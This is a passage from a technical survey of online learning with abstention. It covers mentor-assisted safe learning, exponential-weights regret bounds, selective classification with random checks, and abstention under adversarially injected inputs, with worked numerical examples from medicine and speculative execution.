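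### Why the learner may have to keep asking

Even with local generalization, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove this for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on an adversarial choice of inputs. The proof divides the interval into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the edges to a peak in the middle. The learner can't tell from asking in one section which action is safe in another.

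For example, take a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1. A learner that asks 1,000 times can ask about 1,000 sections at most. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. The average risk each time is only 1 in 40,000, but the expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if the rounds could continue after each one. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is roughly 0.001%, whereas the mentor always avoids it. As T grows, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, in which case the regret approaches 1.

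### When asking can become rare

This construction needs a mentor whose policy (the rule that determines the mentor's actions) could be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that both regret and the rate of asking approach zero if the policy belongs to a known class that meets one of two conditions:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. An adversary may then choose every input.
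- The class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. This means that the adversary chooses a distribution for each input, and no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The midpoint adversary breaks this condition because it puts all the probability on a single reading.

The algorithm has two parts. The first keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it. It asks the mentor at random times, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action based on the weights. This limits how often the proposed action is wrong. The second part asks for help if the mentor hasn't taken the proposed action for any sufficiently similar input. Any wrong action the algorithm still takes is therefore one the mentor took for a similar input, so local generalization limits its harm.

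Local generalization also weakens the midpoint adversary, whose readings get closer and closer together. If the learner asks the mentor in each of the first 30 rounds, the interval in doubt is less than a billionth wide. Either action is then one that the mentor would take at one end of the interval, so with L = 1 each guess adds less than a billionth to the risk. Guessing for the next million rounds adds less than 0.1 percentage points in total. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem is solvable for at least some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave open whether finite VC dimension is always enough when the adversary chooses every input.

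Without local generalization, even finite VC dimension and smooth inputs are not enough, because a single departure from the mentor's policy could guarantee catastrophe. The learner would have to copy the mentor perfectly.

### Actions that change what comes next

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where the learner's actions affect its later situations and some changes are permanent. In the paper's example, a learner must choose between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no learner can guarantee the right choice.

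Regret here compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn by acting separately from the same starting situation. A learner that chooses the bad action therefore adds to its regret in every later round. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the two only on the situations that the learner reaches. Under those definitions, the learner incurs no further regret once it has entered the bad state, because no action there is better than any other.

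The proof shows that an algorithm designed only to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof treats any departure from the mentor's course as the catastrophe. Each round's reward is at most 1, so a departure can reduce total reward over T rounds by at most T. If the learner's actions raise the probability of a departure during the run by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is about 0.1% of T.

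The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per round and the share of rounds with a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one dimension and a million rounds, this factor is 3%. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and reducing it to 10% would take 10²² rounds. This is because the learner has to ask about examples throughout the space of situations, which grows exponentially with n.

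Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and requires a known class of policies and a perfect measure of similarity. Such a measure is hard to obtain. A 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray looks much like a 3 mm one, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, the measure must treat them as very different. Recognizing unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem, even though the learner doesn't need a full description of every situation.

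### Caution without a mentor

A learner without a mentor can still abstain when it is unsure. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the learner chooses in each round between abstaining, for a reward of 0, and following an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be far below zero. If it abstains, it does not find out what the policy would have earned. The learner knows that the policy does well on one familiar input, and that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

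A learner may need to abstain even in the first round, because always acting then can give infinite expected regret if the inputs' average distance from the familiar one is infinite. But abstaining doesn't always keep regret small. Suppose every input is at distance T from the familiar one, and the policy's reward is either 1 on all of them or 1 − L·T on all of them. A learner that never acts has regret T in the first case, and one that tries the policy even once has regret of about L·T in the second, so no learner can keep its regret small compared with T in both cases.

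Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on inputs farther than ln T from the familiar input. It divides the rest of the space into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there. It thus learns from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Average regret approaches zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the proof again assumes i.i.d. inputs. Convergence is also slow. With one-dimensional inputs, none of them beyond the cut-off, the bound on average regret is still about 8% of the largest possible reward after a trillion rounds, ignoring constants.

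## What can be guaranteed when abstentions are priced or compared with a benchmark?

No learner can guarantee both few mistakes and few abstentions on arbitrary data, as the midpoint adversary shows. But a learner can be guaranteed to do almost as well as the best rule in a given finite set. Suppose the set contains ten blood-test thresholds and the adversary tosses a coin for every label over a million rounds. Each rule is wrong about half the time, so a learner that is also wrong half the time has almost no regret. Such guarantees can hold for any data because they don't require the best rule to be good.

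### Exponential weights

The standard way to keep regret low is exponential weights, a method that Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, attribute to Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight, and gives that rule's answer.
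2. It sees the true label and multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η).

The learning rate η determines how quickly rules lose influence. If η is 0.1, each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 10%.

The proof follows the total weight. Let r be the share of the weight held by rules that are wrong in a given round, which is also the learner's chance of a mistake. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − (1 − e^(−η))·r. We can write this factor as e^(−ηm), where m is the "mix loss":

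m = −(1/η) · ln(1 − (1 − e^(−η))·r).

The total weight starts at N, the number of rules. At the end it is still at least the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηM) if that rule made M mistakes. Taking logarithms gives

sum of the mix losses ≤ M + ln(N)/η.

In any round, r exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most M + ln(N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η to √(8 ln(N)/T) makes this bound as small as possible and gives

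regret ≤ √(T · ln(N) / 2).

With ten rules and a million rounds, the bound is 1,073 extra mistakes, or about 0.1% of rounds. With a thousand rules, it rises only to 1,858. The proof requires no assumptions about where the inputs and labels come from, and the bound holds even against an adaptive adversary.

The random pick is necessary because an adversary can make every answer of a deterministic learner wrong. If one rule always answers 0 and another always answers 1, one of them is right in at least half of the T rounds, so the learner's regret is at least T/2.

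### A price for abstaining when the label stays hidden

The simplest way to include abstention is to assign it a loss of c and each mistake a loss of 1. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies this setting with censored feedback, meaning that the learner sees no label after abstaining. Each rule in the paper pairs a classifier with a function that determines when to use it, so the rules may abstain too.

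If the learner answers, it sees the label and can compute every rule's loss. If it abstains, it doesn't see the label and can compute only the loss of the rules that also abstained, which is c each. The ordinary weight update needs every rule's loss, so it can't be used in that case.

Their algorithm, EXP3-ABS, estimates the missing losses. Suppose the rules that would answer the current input hold 10% of the weight, so the algorithm answers with probability 10%. If it answers, it multiplies the losses of those rules by ten, and if it abstains, it records their losses as zero. This makes the estimates correct on average. It also keeps the algorithm from getting stuck abstaining, because each abstention lowers the weight of only the abstaining rules.

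Multiplying by ten makes the estimates noisy, but the noise matters little because it affects rules that together hold only 10% of the weight. In the proof, these two factors cancel exactly. The resulting bound is

regret ≤ √(2(1 + c²) · T · ln(N)).

With ten rules, a million rounds and a price of 0.2, this bound is about 2,190, roughly twice the bound for a learner that always sees the label. If the learner saw only the loss of the rule it followed, the standard bound would grow with √N instead of √ln(N).

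Infinite classes are much harder. For rules whose outputs change gradually with the input, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that grows like T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of input features. The bound also increases by one for each input on which the best rule comes close to its threshold for abstaining. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 316,000, ignoring constants. Their experiments used i.i.d. data and a different algorithm, so they do not test either guarantee.

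When the rules may abstain, regret of order √T is unavoidable even if the learner sees every label. Suppose one rule always abstains, with a loss of 0.2 per round, and another always answers 0 and is wrong either 19.96% or 20.04% of the time. Answering is better in the first case and abstaining is better in the second, but telling the two cases apart takes on the order of a million labels. Choosing the wrong option for a million rounds gives an expected regret of 400.

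### Why regret can stop growing

Neu and Zhivotovskiy study a more favourable setting, in which the learner may abstain but the rules may not. The learner sees the label in every round, and the price of abstaining is below one half. At a price of one half or more, abstaining would be no better than tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of one half.

Their learner updates the weights as before, but is more likely to abstain the closer the weighted vote is. If a share v of the weight favours the more popular label, it abstains with probability 2(1 − v) and otherwise predicts that label.

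| Weight behind the popular label | Chance of abstaining | Chance of giving that label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

With this rule, the regret is at most

ln(N) / (1 − 2c)

however many rounds there are. With ten rules and a price of 0.4, this is about 12. Without abstention, the bound after a million rounds is 1,073.

To see why, let r again be the share of weight on wrong rules. If the popular label is right, the learner abstains with probability 2r, so its expected loss is 2cr. If it is wrong, the learner abstains with probability 2(1 − r) and otherwise makes a mistake. One formula covers both cases:

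expected loss = r − (1 − 2c) · min(r, 1 − r).

A learner that can't abstain has an expected loss of r, which exceeds the mix loss by up to η/8. Adding up this excess over T rounds is what makes ordinary regret grow. The excess tends to be largest when the vote is close, and that is also when abstaining saves the most. If η is at most 1 − 2c, the saving covers the excess completely:

expected loss ≤ mix loss, for every r.

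The sum of the mix losses is at most M + ln(N)/η, so the term ηT/8 disappears from the regret bound.

The inequality has a geometric proof. As r goes from 0 to 1, the expected loss follows two straight lines, the first with slope 2c and the second with slope 2(1 − c). The mix loss also goes from 0 to 1, along a curve that bends upwards and so lies above its tangents. The inequality therefore holds if the curve starts at least as steeply as the first line and ends no more steeply than the second, which is true for η up to 1 − 2c. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also state a bound half as large, using an η twice as large, but their proof of it relies on a false inequality, (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2.

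As c approaches one half, the saving vanishes and the bound grows. With ten rules, the bound is 115 at a price of 0.49 and 1,151 at 0.499. At 0.499, the ordinary bound for a million rounds is slightly better, at 1,073, and the learner can achieve it with a larger η. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that, for prices between one quarter and one half, no learner can improve on the better of these two bounds by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses i.i.d. data, so the worst case with an adversary is not much worse than the worst case with i.i.d. data.

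The price may also change from round to round. Suppose it is one half in 10,000 of the million rounds and at most 0.4 in the rest. With a suitable η, the regret is at most 107, the same bound as for an ordinary problem with 10,000 rounds. An adaptive version doesn't need to know the prices in advance, but its bound is roughly twice as large.

These bounds limit the average regret over the learner's random choices, so an occasional run can still have much higher regret. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) gives the first bound of order ln(N) that holds with high probability.

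Low regret also doesn't guarantee that the learner will answer often. If each abstention adds 0.4 to the loss and the best rule is wrong in 1% of a million rounds, the learner's total loss is at most about 10,012, so it abstains at most about 25,000 times. But if the best rule is wrong in 40% of rounds, a learner could abstain in every round without exceeding the regret bound.

### Counting mistakes and abstentions separately

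With a single penalty per abstention, a learner can also make more mistakes as long as it abstains less. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by bounding mistakes and abstentions separately. In one of its examples, a smart speaker either handles a request itself or abstains by sending it to an accurate but costly model in the cloud, whose answer provides the label. The speaker therefore receives labels only when it abstains, which is the reverse of censored feedback.

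The learner has a finite set of rules that may abstain, including one that always abstains. Its benchmark is the rule that abstains least among those that make no mistakes on the whole stream. This benchmark always exists because the rule that always abstains is never wrong. The aim is to make few mistakes and few excess abstentions, meaning those beyond the benchmark's total.

The algorithm keeps a list of rules that it has not yet seen make a mistake. For each input it works as follows:

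1. If every rule on the list abstains, abstain.
2. Otherwise, abstain anyway with a small probability p, as a random check. Use the label to remove every rule that gave a wrong answer.
3. If there is no check, give a label that some rule on the list gives.

The benchmark rule is never wrong, so it stays on the list. Whenever the benchmark answers, the learner abstains only for a random check, so there are at most about pT excess abstentions.

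The bound on mistakes relies on a sampling lemma. The adversary must fix the input and label before the learner decides at random whether to check. Each time a rule on the list is wrong, the learner therefore catches it with probability p, whatever the adversary has seen before. The chance that a rule makes k mistakes without being caught is at most (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, the chance of 300 uncaught mistakes is less than 5%.

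Every wrong answer from the learner comes from some rule on the list, so adding up the limits for all N rules bounds the learner's mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most

9N · ln(2N/δ) / p mistakes

and at most

pT + √(2p(1 − p)T · ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ) excess abstentions.

The suggested value of p is √(N/T). With ten rules, a million rounds and δ = 5%, p is 0.32%, and the bounds are about 170,500 mistakes and 3,300 excess abstentions. A learner could therefore be wrong in 17% of rounds and still meet the guarantee. The mistake bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the same formula gives 1.7% for 100 million rounds.

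The constant 9 accounts for much of the problem. It comes from a more general form of the lemma that also covers rules caught once, a case this proof doesn't need. If we use (1 − p)^k directly and allow each rule a failure probability of δ/(2N), the bound on mistakes is about nine times lower. The choice of p also affects the bound.

| Chance of a check, p | Mistakes, published bound | Mistakes, direct calculation | Excess abstentions |
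|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% | 170,500 | 19,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.77% | 70,000 | 7,800 | 7,900 |
| 2.3% | 23,400 | 2,600 | 23,400 |

With a check rate of 0.77%, the direct calculation limits both mistakes and excess abstentions to less than 1% of rounds.

### The best possible trade-off

If the learner sets p to T^(−a), for any a between 0 and 1, it makes on the order of T^a mistakes and T^(1−a) excess abstentions, ignoring logarithms and the number of rules. At a = ½, both grow like √T. A larger a means fewer checks and more mistakes.

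Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve a trade-off that scales better with T. Suppose every input is the same and there are two rules, one that always answers 1 and one that always abstains. If the label is always 1, the first rule is the benchmark and every abstention is an excess one. If the label is instead 0 once in 1,000 rounds on average, the second rule is the benchmark and abstaining is always right.

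A learner can tell the worlds apart only by abstaining and seeing a 0. In the second world, a learner that abstains 1,000 times in a million rounds still has a 37% chance of never seeing one. If that happens, it answers 1 in all the other rounds and makes about 1,000 mistakes, so its expected number of mistakes is at least about 370. Fewer abstentions would make it more likely to miss the rare label. In general, the product of the two bounds must be at least of order T. The labels in this example are i.i.d., so the limit comes from the restricted feedback, not from an adversary.

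It is not known how the bounds must depend on N, the number of rules. The algorithm's mistake bound grows in proportion to N because an adversary can make the rules fail one after another, each after about 1/p mistakes. With a million rules and a million rounds, the bound does not rule out a mistake in every round.

For large sets of rules, Gangrade and colleagues give an algorithm based on weights, whose bounds grow only with ln(N). It combines the same random checks with a small penalty for each abstention. Suppose there are a million rules and a million rounds, and the benchmark abstains 100,000 times. With a check rate of 5% and a penalty of 0.001, the algorithm makes, in expectation, at most about 4,600 mistakes and about 78,000 excess abstentions. However, its bounds have a worse dependence on T. If mistakes and excess abstentions must grow equally fast, the guarantee is of order T^(2/3)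 instead of √T.

A third algorithm achieves the original trade-off with logarithmic dependence on N, but its mistake bound assumes i.i.d. data. This is the algorithm that Gangrade and colleagues tested, using 600 selective classifiers on photographs and on chemical sensor readings. In the sensor task, the classifiers used eight of the 16 sensors, and abstaining meant consulting a model that used all 16.

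None of the 600 classifiers was free of mistakes, so the algorithm had to allow each one a small error rate before removing it. In runs of up to 4,000 rounds, it abstained about as often as the classifier with the fewest mistakes, or less often. The data came in random order, so these results support the method under i.i.d. conditions but provide little evidence of how it would perform against an adversary.

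### What later methods assume

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) limits the error rate instead of the number of mistakes. For each patient, a hospital either predicts whether the patient is ill or pays for a test that reveals the answer. With high probability, the share of wrong diagnoses must stay below a target at every point in the stream. The method needs only on the order of √T more tests than a reference policy that already knows how the patients and their risks are distributed.

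Both parts of this guarantee require that patients are i.i.d. and that their risk of illness follows a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The error rate is the share of errors among all patients, including those tested, so the target does not limit selective risk.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets an adversary choose the inputs and the set of experts available in each round, but assumes that labels come from a fixed distribution given the input, so it allows covariate shift but not conditional shift. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies regret bounds to confidence thresholds when the only feedback is the loss of the threshold used.

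### When the benchmark itself is poor

If every rule in the set becomes unreliable after a shift, low regret does not guarantee few mistakes. With ten rules that are each wrong 40% of the time, exponential weights may make about 400,000 mistakes in a million rounds and still satisfy its regret bound.

Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner can do even worse if the rules fail together. Suppose all ten were trained on data from one hospital and give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar kind of scan. The vote is unanimous, so the learner never abstains on such scans, however small the penalty for abstaining. Seeing the correct labels does not help, because all the rules lose weight at the same rate.

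One remedy is to include a rule that always abstains. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.2 and there are ten other rules, Cortes and colleagues' bound then limits the total loss over a million rounds to about 202,000, however badly those ten perform. *Bandits with Abstention under Expert Advice* (2024) uses a similar idea for rewards that an adversary fixes in advance. Abstaining earns zero and other actions earn between −1 and 1, so a policy that always abstains gives the learner a benchmark of zero. This benchmark limits the harm, but the learner may match it by answering almost nothing.

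A learner can also have low regret against a fixed benchmark while failing to adapt to a change it could have followed. Suppose one rule is always right for 900,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 100,000, while a second rule is wrong in 30% of the first 900,000 rounds and always right afterward. The second rule has made 270,000 mistakes by the time of the change, so exponential weights will keep following the first rule and be wrong in nearly all of the last 100,000 rounds. Its regret stays close to zero because the first rule is still the best fixed rule overall.

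Gangrade and colleagues' algorithm reacts sooner. With a check rate of 0.32%, it has a 95% chance of removing the first rule within about 950 mistakes. By then it has almost certainly removed the second rule for its earlier mistakes, so it abstains from then on if there are no other useful rules.

The learner can make use of the second rule by competing with a benchmark that changes over time. It can treat every schedule, such as "use the first rule until round 900,000 and then the second", as a separate rule. Ten rules and a million rounds give about 90 million schedules with one switch. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of schedules, so it rises from 1,073 to about 3,000. The best schedule in the example makes no mistakes, so the learner would make at most about 3,000 instead of almost 100,000.

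There are too many schedules to track one by one, but more efficient algorithms achieve similar bounds. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) obtains bounds for several kinds of changing benchmark by first limiting regret on every interval of rounds. The bounds are still weaker when the benchmark changes often. With 10,000 switches in a million rounds, the bound from counting schedules is about 200,000 extra mistakes, or 20% of all rounds.

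## What changes if abstaining on adversarial inputs costs nothing?

If every abstention is penalized, an adversary can cause a large loss just by sending inputs that the learner cannot safely answer. But in many applications, nobody needs an answer to those inputs. In 2023, Goel and colleagues therefore proposed a model that penalizes abstentions only on ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can keep both its mistakes and its penalized abstentions very low, however many adversarial inputs the stream contains.

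### The injection model

At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution of clean inputs and a true rule from the learner's class. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it does, it may choose any input it likes. Otherwise the input is a fresh, independent draw from the clean distribution.
3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and gives a label or abstains.
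4. The learner sees the true label.

The adversary may react to everything that has happened so far, and it may inject half of the inputs or even all of them. It has to decide whether to inject an input before it sees the clean draw. It cannot falsify labels, so an injected input gets the label that the true rule assigns to it.

A mistake counts in every round, but an abstention counts, or is "charged", only if the input was clean. For example, a learner that makes 20 mistakes and abstains on 5,000 injected inputs and three clean ones has a total error of 23. As Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, the learner can never compute this total. It can count its mistakes, but it gets no feedback on which abstentions were charged.

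In PQ learning, the batch counterpart of this model, the learner starts with a clean training set, whereas here its only labelled examples come from the mixed stream it has to predict.

### Why the midpoint adversary loses its power

Suppose the learner in the blood-test threshold example answers only where all the rules in the version space agree. The midpoint adversary can still make it abstain in every round, but those abstentions no longer carry a penalty. The attack also helps the learner, because each true label halves the interval in doubt. After 20 midpoints, the interval is less than a millionth of its original width, and a clean reading will almost never fall in it.

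The learner also abstains on few clean readings when the adversary injects more harmful ones. The chance that the n-th clean reading falls in the disagreement region left by the earlier clean ones is at most 2/n. Injected readings come with true labels, so they can only shrink that region. An adaptive adversary can choose when the next clean reading arrives, but not its value. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes no mistakes and averages at most about 19 charged abstentions.

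The learner never needs to identify which inputs the adversary injected, which would be nearly impossible because an injected input can look completely ordinary. Such an input does no harm, because either the surviving rules agree on it and the answer is right, or the learner abstains and gets a useful label.

This learner fails for richer classes, such as the illness intervals from the PQ learning example. If 99 evenly spaced readings have all been healthy, the interval could lie in any of the 100 gaps, so the learner abstains on every new reading, clean or not. It would do better to answer "healthy", because that is probably right for a clean reading, and a mistake would reveal which gap contains the interval. The learner therefore needs a way to measure how much it would learn from a mistake.

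### Shattering probabilities

A learner that knows the clean distribution could replace the class with a finite list of rules that approximates it, such as 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds, but this can fail against an adversary. If the true rule is on the list, following the majority of the rules not yet ruled out causes at most 13 mistakes and no abstentions. Suppose instead that the true threshold is 0.50005 and the nearest ones on the list are 0.5000 and 0.5001. An adversary can inject readings of 0.50003, which is healthy, and 0.50007, which is ill, and no rule on the list labels both correctly. Evenly spread clean readings would fall between the two listed thresholds only once in 10,000 rounds on average, but an adversary can put every reading there.

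For a version space V, Goel and colleagues define ρ_k(V) as the probability that V shatters k independent clean draws, meaning that its rules can label those draws in every possible way. For k = 1, this is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region. For k above the VC dimension d, it is zero.

In the interval example, with clean readings spread evenly over the range, ρ₁ is 100% because any single new reading could be ill. But two new readings can both be ill only if they fall in the same gap, so ρ₂ is just 1%. Suppose a new reading arrives in the middle of a gap. If it is healthy, ρ₂ falls only to 0.995%. If it is ill, ρ₂ falls to 0.005%, because the interval must contain that reading. "Healthy" is therefore the safer answer, since a mistake would reduce ρ₂ by a factor of 200.

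### The 2023 algorithm

The algorithm starts at level k = d and works down. At level k, it does the following in each round:

1. It computes what ρ_k would be if the new input had label 0, and what it would be if the label were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value.
4. It removes the rules that don't fit the true label. If ρ_k is now T^(−k) or less, it moves to level k − 1.

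After level 1, it answers only where all the remaining rules agree.

A mistake means that the label with the smaller value was correct, so ρ_k falls by at least 40%. It starts at no more than 1, and the level ends when ρ_k reaches T^(−k). With T = 10,000, level k therefore allows about 18k mistakes. The count restarts at each level, because ρ_(k−1) may still be close to 1 when the learner gets there. The total over all levels is of order d² · log T.

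The limit on charged abstentions comes from a fact about shattering. Divide the version space into V₀, the rules that give input x the label 0, and V₁, the rules that give it the label 1. If either part shatters a set of k clean draws, then so does V. If both parts do, V shatters the draws and x together, because V₀ supplies every pattern with x labelled 0 and V₁ every pattern with x labelled 1. It follows that

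ρ_k(V₀) + ρ_k(V₁) ≤ ρ_k(V) + σ_k(x),

where σ_k(x) is the probability that V shatters x together with k clean draws. If x is itself a clean draw, that makes k + 1 clean draws, so the average of σ_k(x) over clean inputs is ρ_(k+1)(V).

When the learner abstains, the left side is at least 1.2 · ρ_k(V), so σ_k(x) is at least 0.2 · ρ_k(V). By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, this happens for a clean input with probability at most 5ρ_(k+1)/ρ_k. The learner reached level k because ρ_(k+1) had fallen to T^(−k−1), and it remains there because ρ_k is above T^(−k), so the probability is at most 5/T per round.

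An injected input can have a σ_k(x) far above the clean average, and the learner may abstain on it every time, but those abstentions don't count against the learner. Goel and colleagues allow for T rounds at every level and conclude that at most 6d abstentions count in expectation. This overcounts the rounds, since the levels share the same T rounds. Heinzler later corrected some inaccuracies in the original proofs.

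### One measure for all levels

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with d, not d². Blanchard and colleagues later proved this by combining all the levels into a single quantity, the weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V).

The user chooses the weight β. For each new input, the learner computes Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁). If both are more than three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value. It removes rules only after a mistake, so it does not need to see a label when it abstains.

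After a mistake, the learner is left with the part that had the smaller potential, which is at most three quarters of the old value. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains. After M mistakes we therefore have (3/4)^M · (1 + β)^d ≥ 1, or

M ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

There is only one count here, and it never restarts. This removes the extra factor of d.

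For abstentions, we can multiply the earlier inequality by β^k and add up the results for all k. If the learner abstains, Θ(V₀) + Θ(V₁) is more than 1.5 · Θ(V), so the sum of the terms β^k · σ_k(x) must exceed half of Θ(V). For a clean input, the average of that sum is

ρ₁ + β·ρ₂ + … + β^(d−1)·ρ_d = (Θ(V) − 1)/β.

These are the terms of the potential, each divided by β. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of charged abstentions over T rounds is at most 2T/β. With β = T, this bound is two for any VC dimension.

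The table shows how many mistakes the two methods allow in 10,000 rounds, with β = 10,000 for the second.

| VC dimension | Level by level | Weighted potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 32 |
| 3 | 111 | 96 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 50 | No useful limit | 1,600 |

The older method does better in the first row only because its cut-off for abstaining is 60% instead of 75%. With a 60% cut-off, the weighted potential would also allow 18 mistakes per unit of VC dimension, but the limit on penalized abstentions would rise from two to five.

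### Thresholds over 10,000 rounds

For thresholds, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the probability that a clean reading falls in the interval still in doubt. With T = β = 10,000, the potential starts at 10,001. The general bounds give at most 32 mistakes and two expected charged abstentions, whether the adversary injects ten readings or 9,000.

Suppose clean readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the midpoint adversary contradicts every answer. Either label for the first reading, 0.5, would reduce the potential to 5,001, about half its current value, so the learner answers and is wrong. Each further mistake halves w. After 14 mistakes, the potential is 1.61, and either label would reduce it only to 1.31, or 81% of its current value, so the learner abstains on this and every later midpoint, without penalty.

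A direct calculation for thresholds shows that no adversary can force more than 15 mistakes and that the learner abstains only when w is below 1/10,000. The expected number of abstentions counted against it is therefore less than one.

Users who mind one kind of error more than the other can change β. These are the general bounds for VC dimension 1:

| β | Mistakes, at most | Expected charged abstentions, at most |
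|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 48 | 0.02 |

In the last row, there is at least a 98% chance that the learner never abstains on a clean input.

For thresholds, the simpler learner may still be the better choice. It makes no mistakes, has about 19 charged abstentions, and doesn't need to know the clean distribution. The potential is more useful for classes such as intervals, where the simpler learner can abstain on nearly everything.

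None of these bounds limits the selective risk. If the adversary injects 9,900 of the 10,000 readings, the learner might answer all 100 clean readings correctly and 15 injected ones wrongly. Its selective risk would then be 13%, even though it met its guarantee.

### If the clean distribution is not exactly known

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, call knowledge of the clean distribution a strong assumption in both theory and practice. A hospital could estimate that distribution from old scans, even without labels. The estimation is easy for thresholds because the learner only needs the probability of one interval.

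For larger classes, the learner needs to know the clean distribution in far more detail. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the 2023 algorithm assumes exact answers to questions about this distribution, and that estimating them in a straightforward way would take a number of samples that grows like T to a power proportional to d. With d = 10 and T = 10,000, the algorithm has to tell whether ρ₁₀ is above or below 10^(−40). The weighted potential has the same problem because it multiplies ρ₁₀ by 10^40. According to Blanchard and colleagues, computing the potential would also typically take time exponential in d.

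The mistake bound, unlike the other guarantee, does not depend on the learner assuming the correct distribution. Its proof uses only the facts that probabilities are at most 1, that V cannot shatter more than d inputs, and that the true rule remains in V, all of which hold for any assumed distribution. A learner that is completely wrong about the distribution of clean inputs will therefore still make at most 32 mistakes on thresholds.

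A learner that assumes the wrong distribution may abstain too often. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common as the learner assumes, the limit on charged abstentions rises from 2 to 20. If the true and assumed distributions have a total variation distance of 1%, it rises to 102. Covariate shift in the clean inputs has the same effect, so it reduces coverage but not accuracy. A learner with no knowledge of the distribution can't match these guarantees, since Edelman and Goel prove that its total error must grow like √T for some classes of VC dimension 1.

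### What true labels require

If a false label after an answer removes the true rule from the version space, the mistake bound no longer holds. For example, if the true threshold is 0.5 and the learner gets a reading of 0.9 falsely labeled "healthy", it will keep only thresholds above 0.9 and treat an ill patient with a reading of 0.7 as healthy. Conditional shift can have the same effect.

Goel and colleagues' guarantee for a known distribution does, however, cover an adversary that switches between rules that fit every label so far.

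In medicine, true labels are hard to get because diagnoses can be wrong. A forged scan may have no true label if it doesn't come from a real patient. In driving, the label might be what a human driver does after taking over, but two good drivers may do different things.

Blanchard and colleagues give speculative execution as an example where the labels are reliable. A computer guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch before evaluating the condition. Abstaining means waiting for the computer to evaluate the condition, which reveals the correct branch with certainty. The other assumptions fit less well. Successive branches in a program are often not independent draws, and the potential may take far too long to compute for a decision that is meant to save time.

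### When abstaining uses up someone's time

Speculative execution also fits abstention without a penalty well. If an attacker submits a program full of unpredictable branches, the computer waits at each one, and the program runs no slower than it would without speculation. The model protects the speedup on ordinary programs.

Abstention is less clearly free when a person has to step in. Goel and colleagues have in mind a doctor who declines to diagnose unfamiliar symptoms, and a car that hands control to its driver in unfamiliar weather. In a single case, this caution does little harm compared with a serious error. But the model puts no limit on the number of free abstentions, and people can handle only a limited number of cases.

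Suppose a clinic's specialists can review 100 scans a day, and the program normally refers ten to them. An attacker then submits 1,000 strange scans, and the program abstains on all of them. If the specialists review the 1,010 referrals in random order, they reach only about one of the ten genuine cases that day. Under the model, only abstentions on genuine scans count, and there are still ten of those, so the attack does no measured harm.

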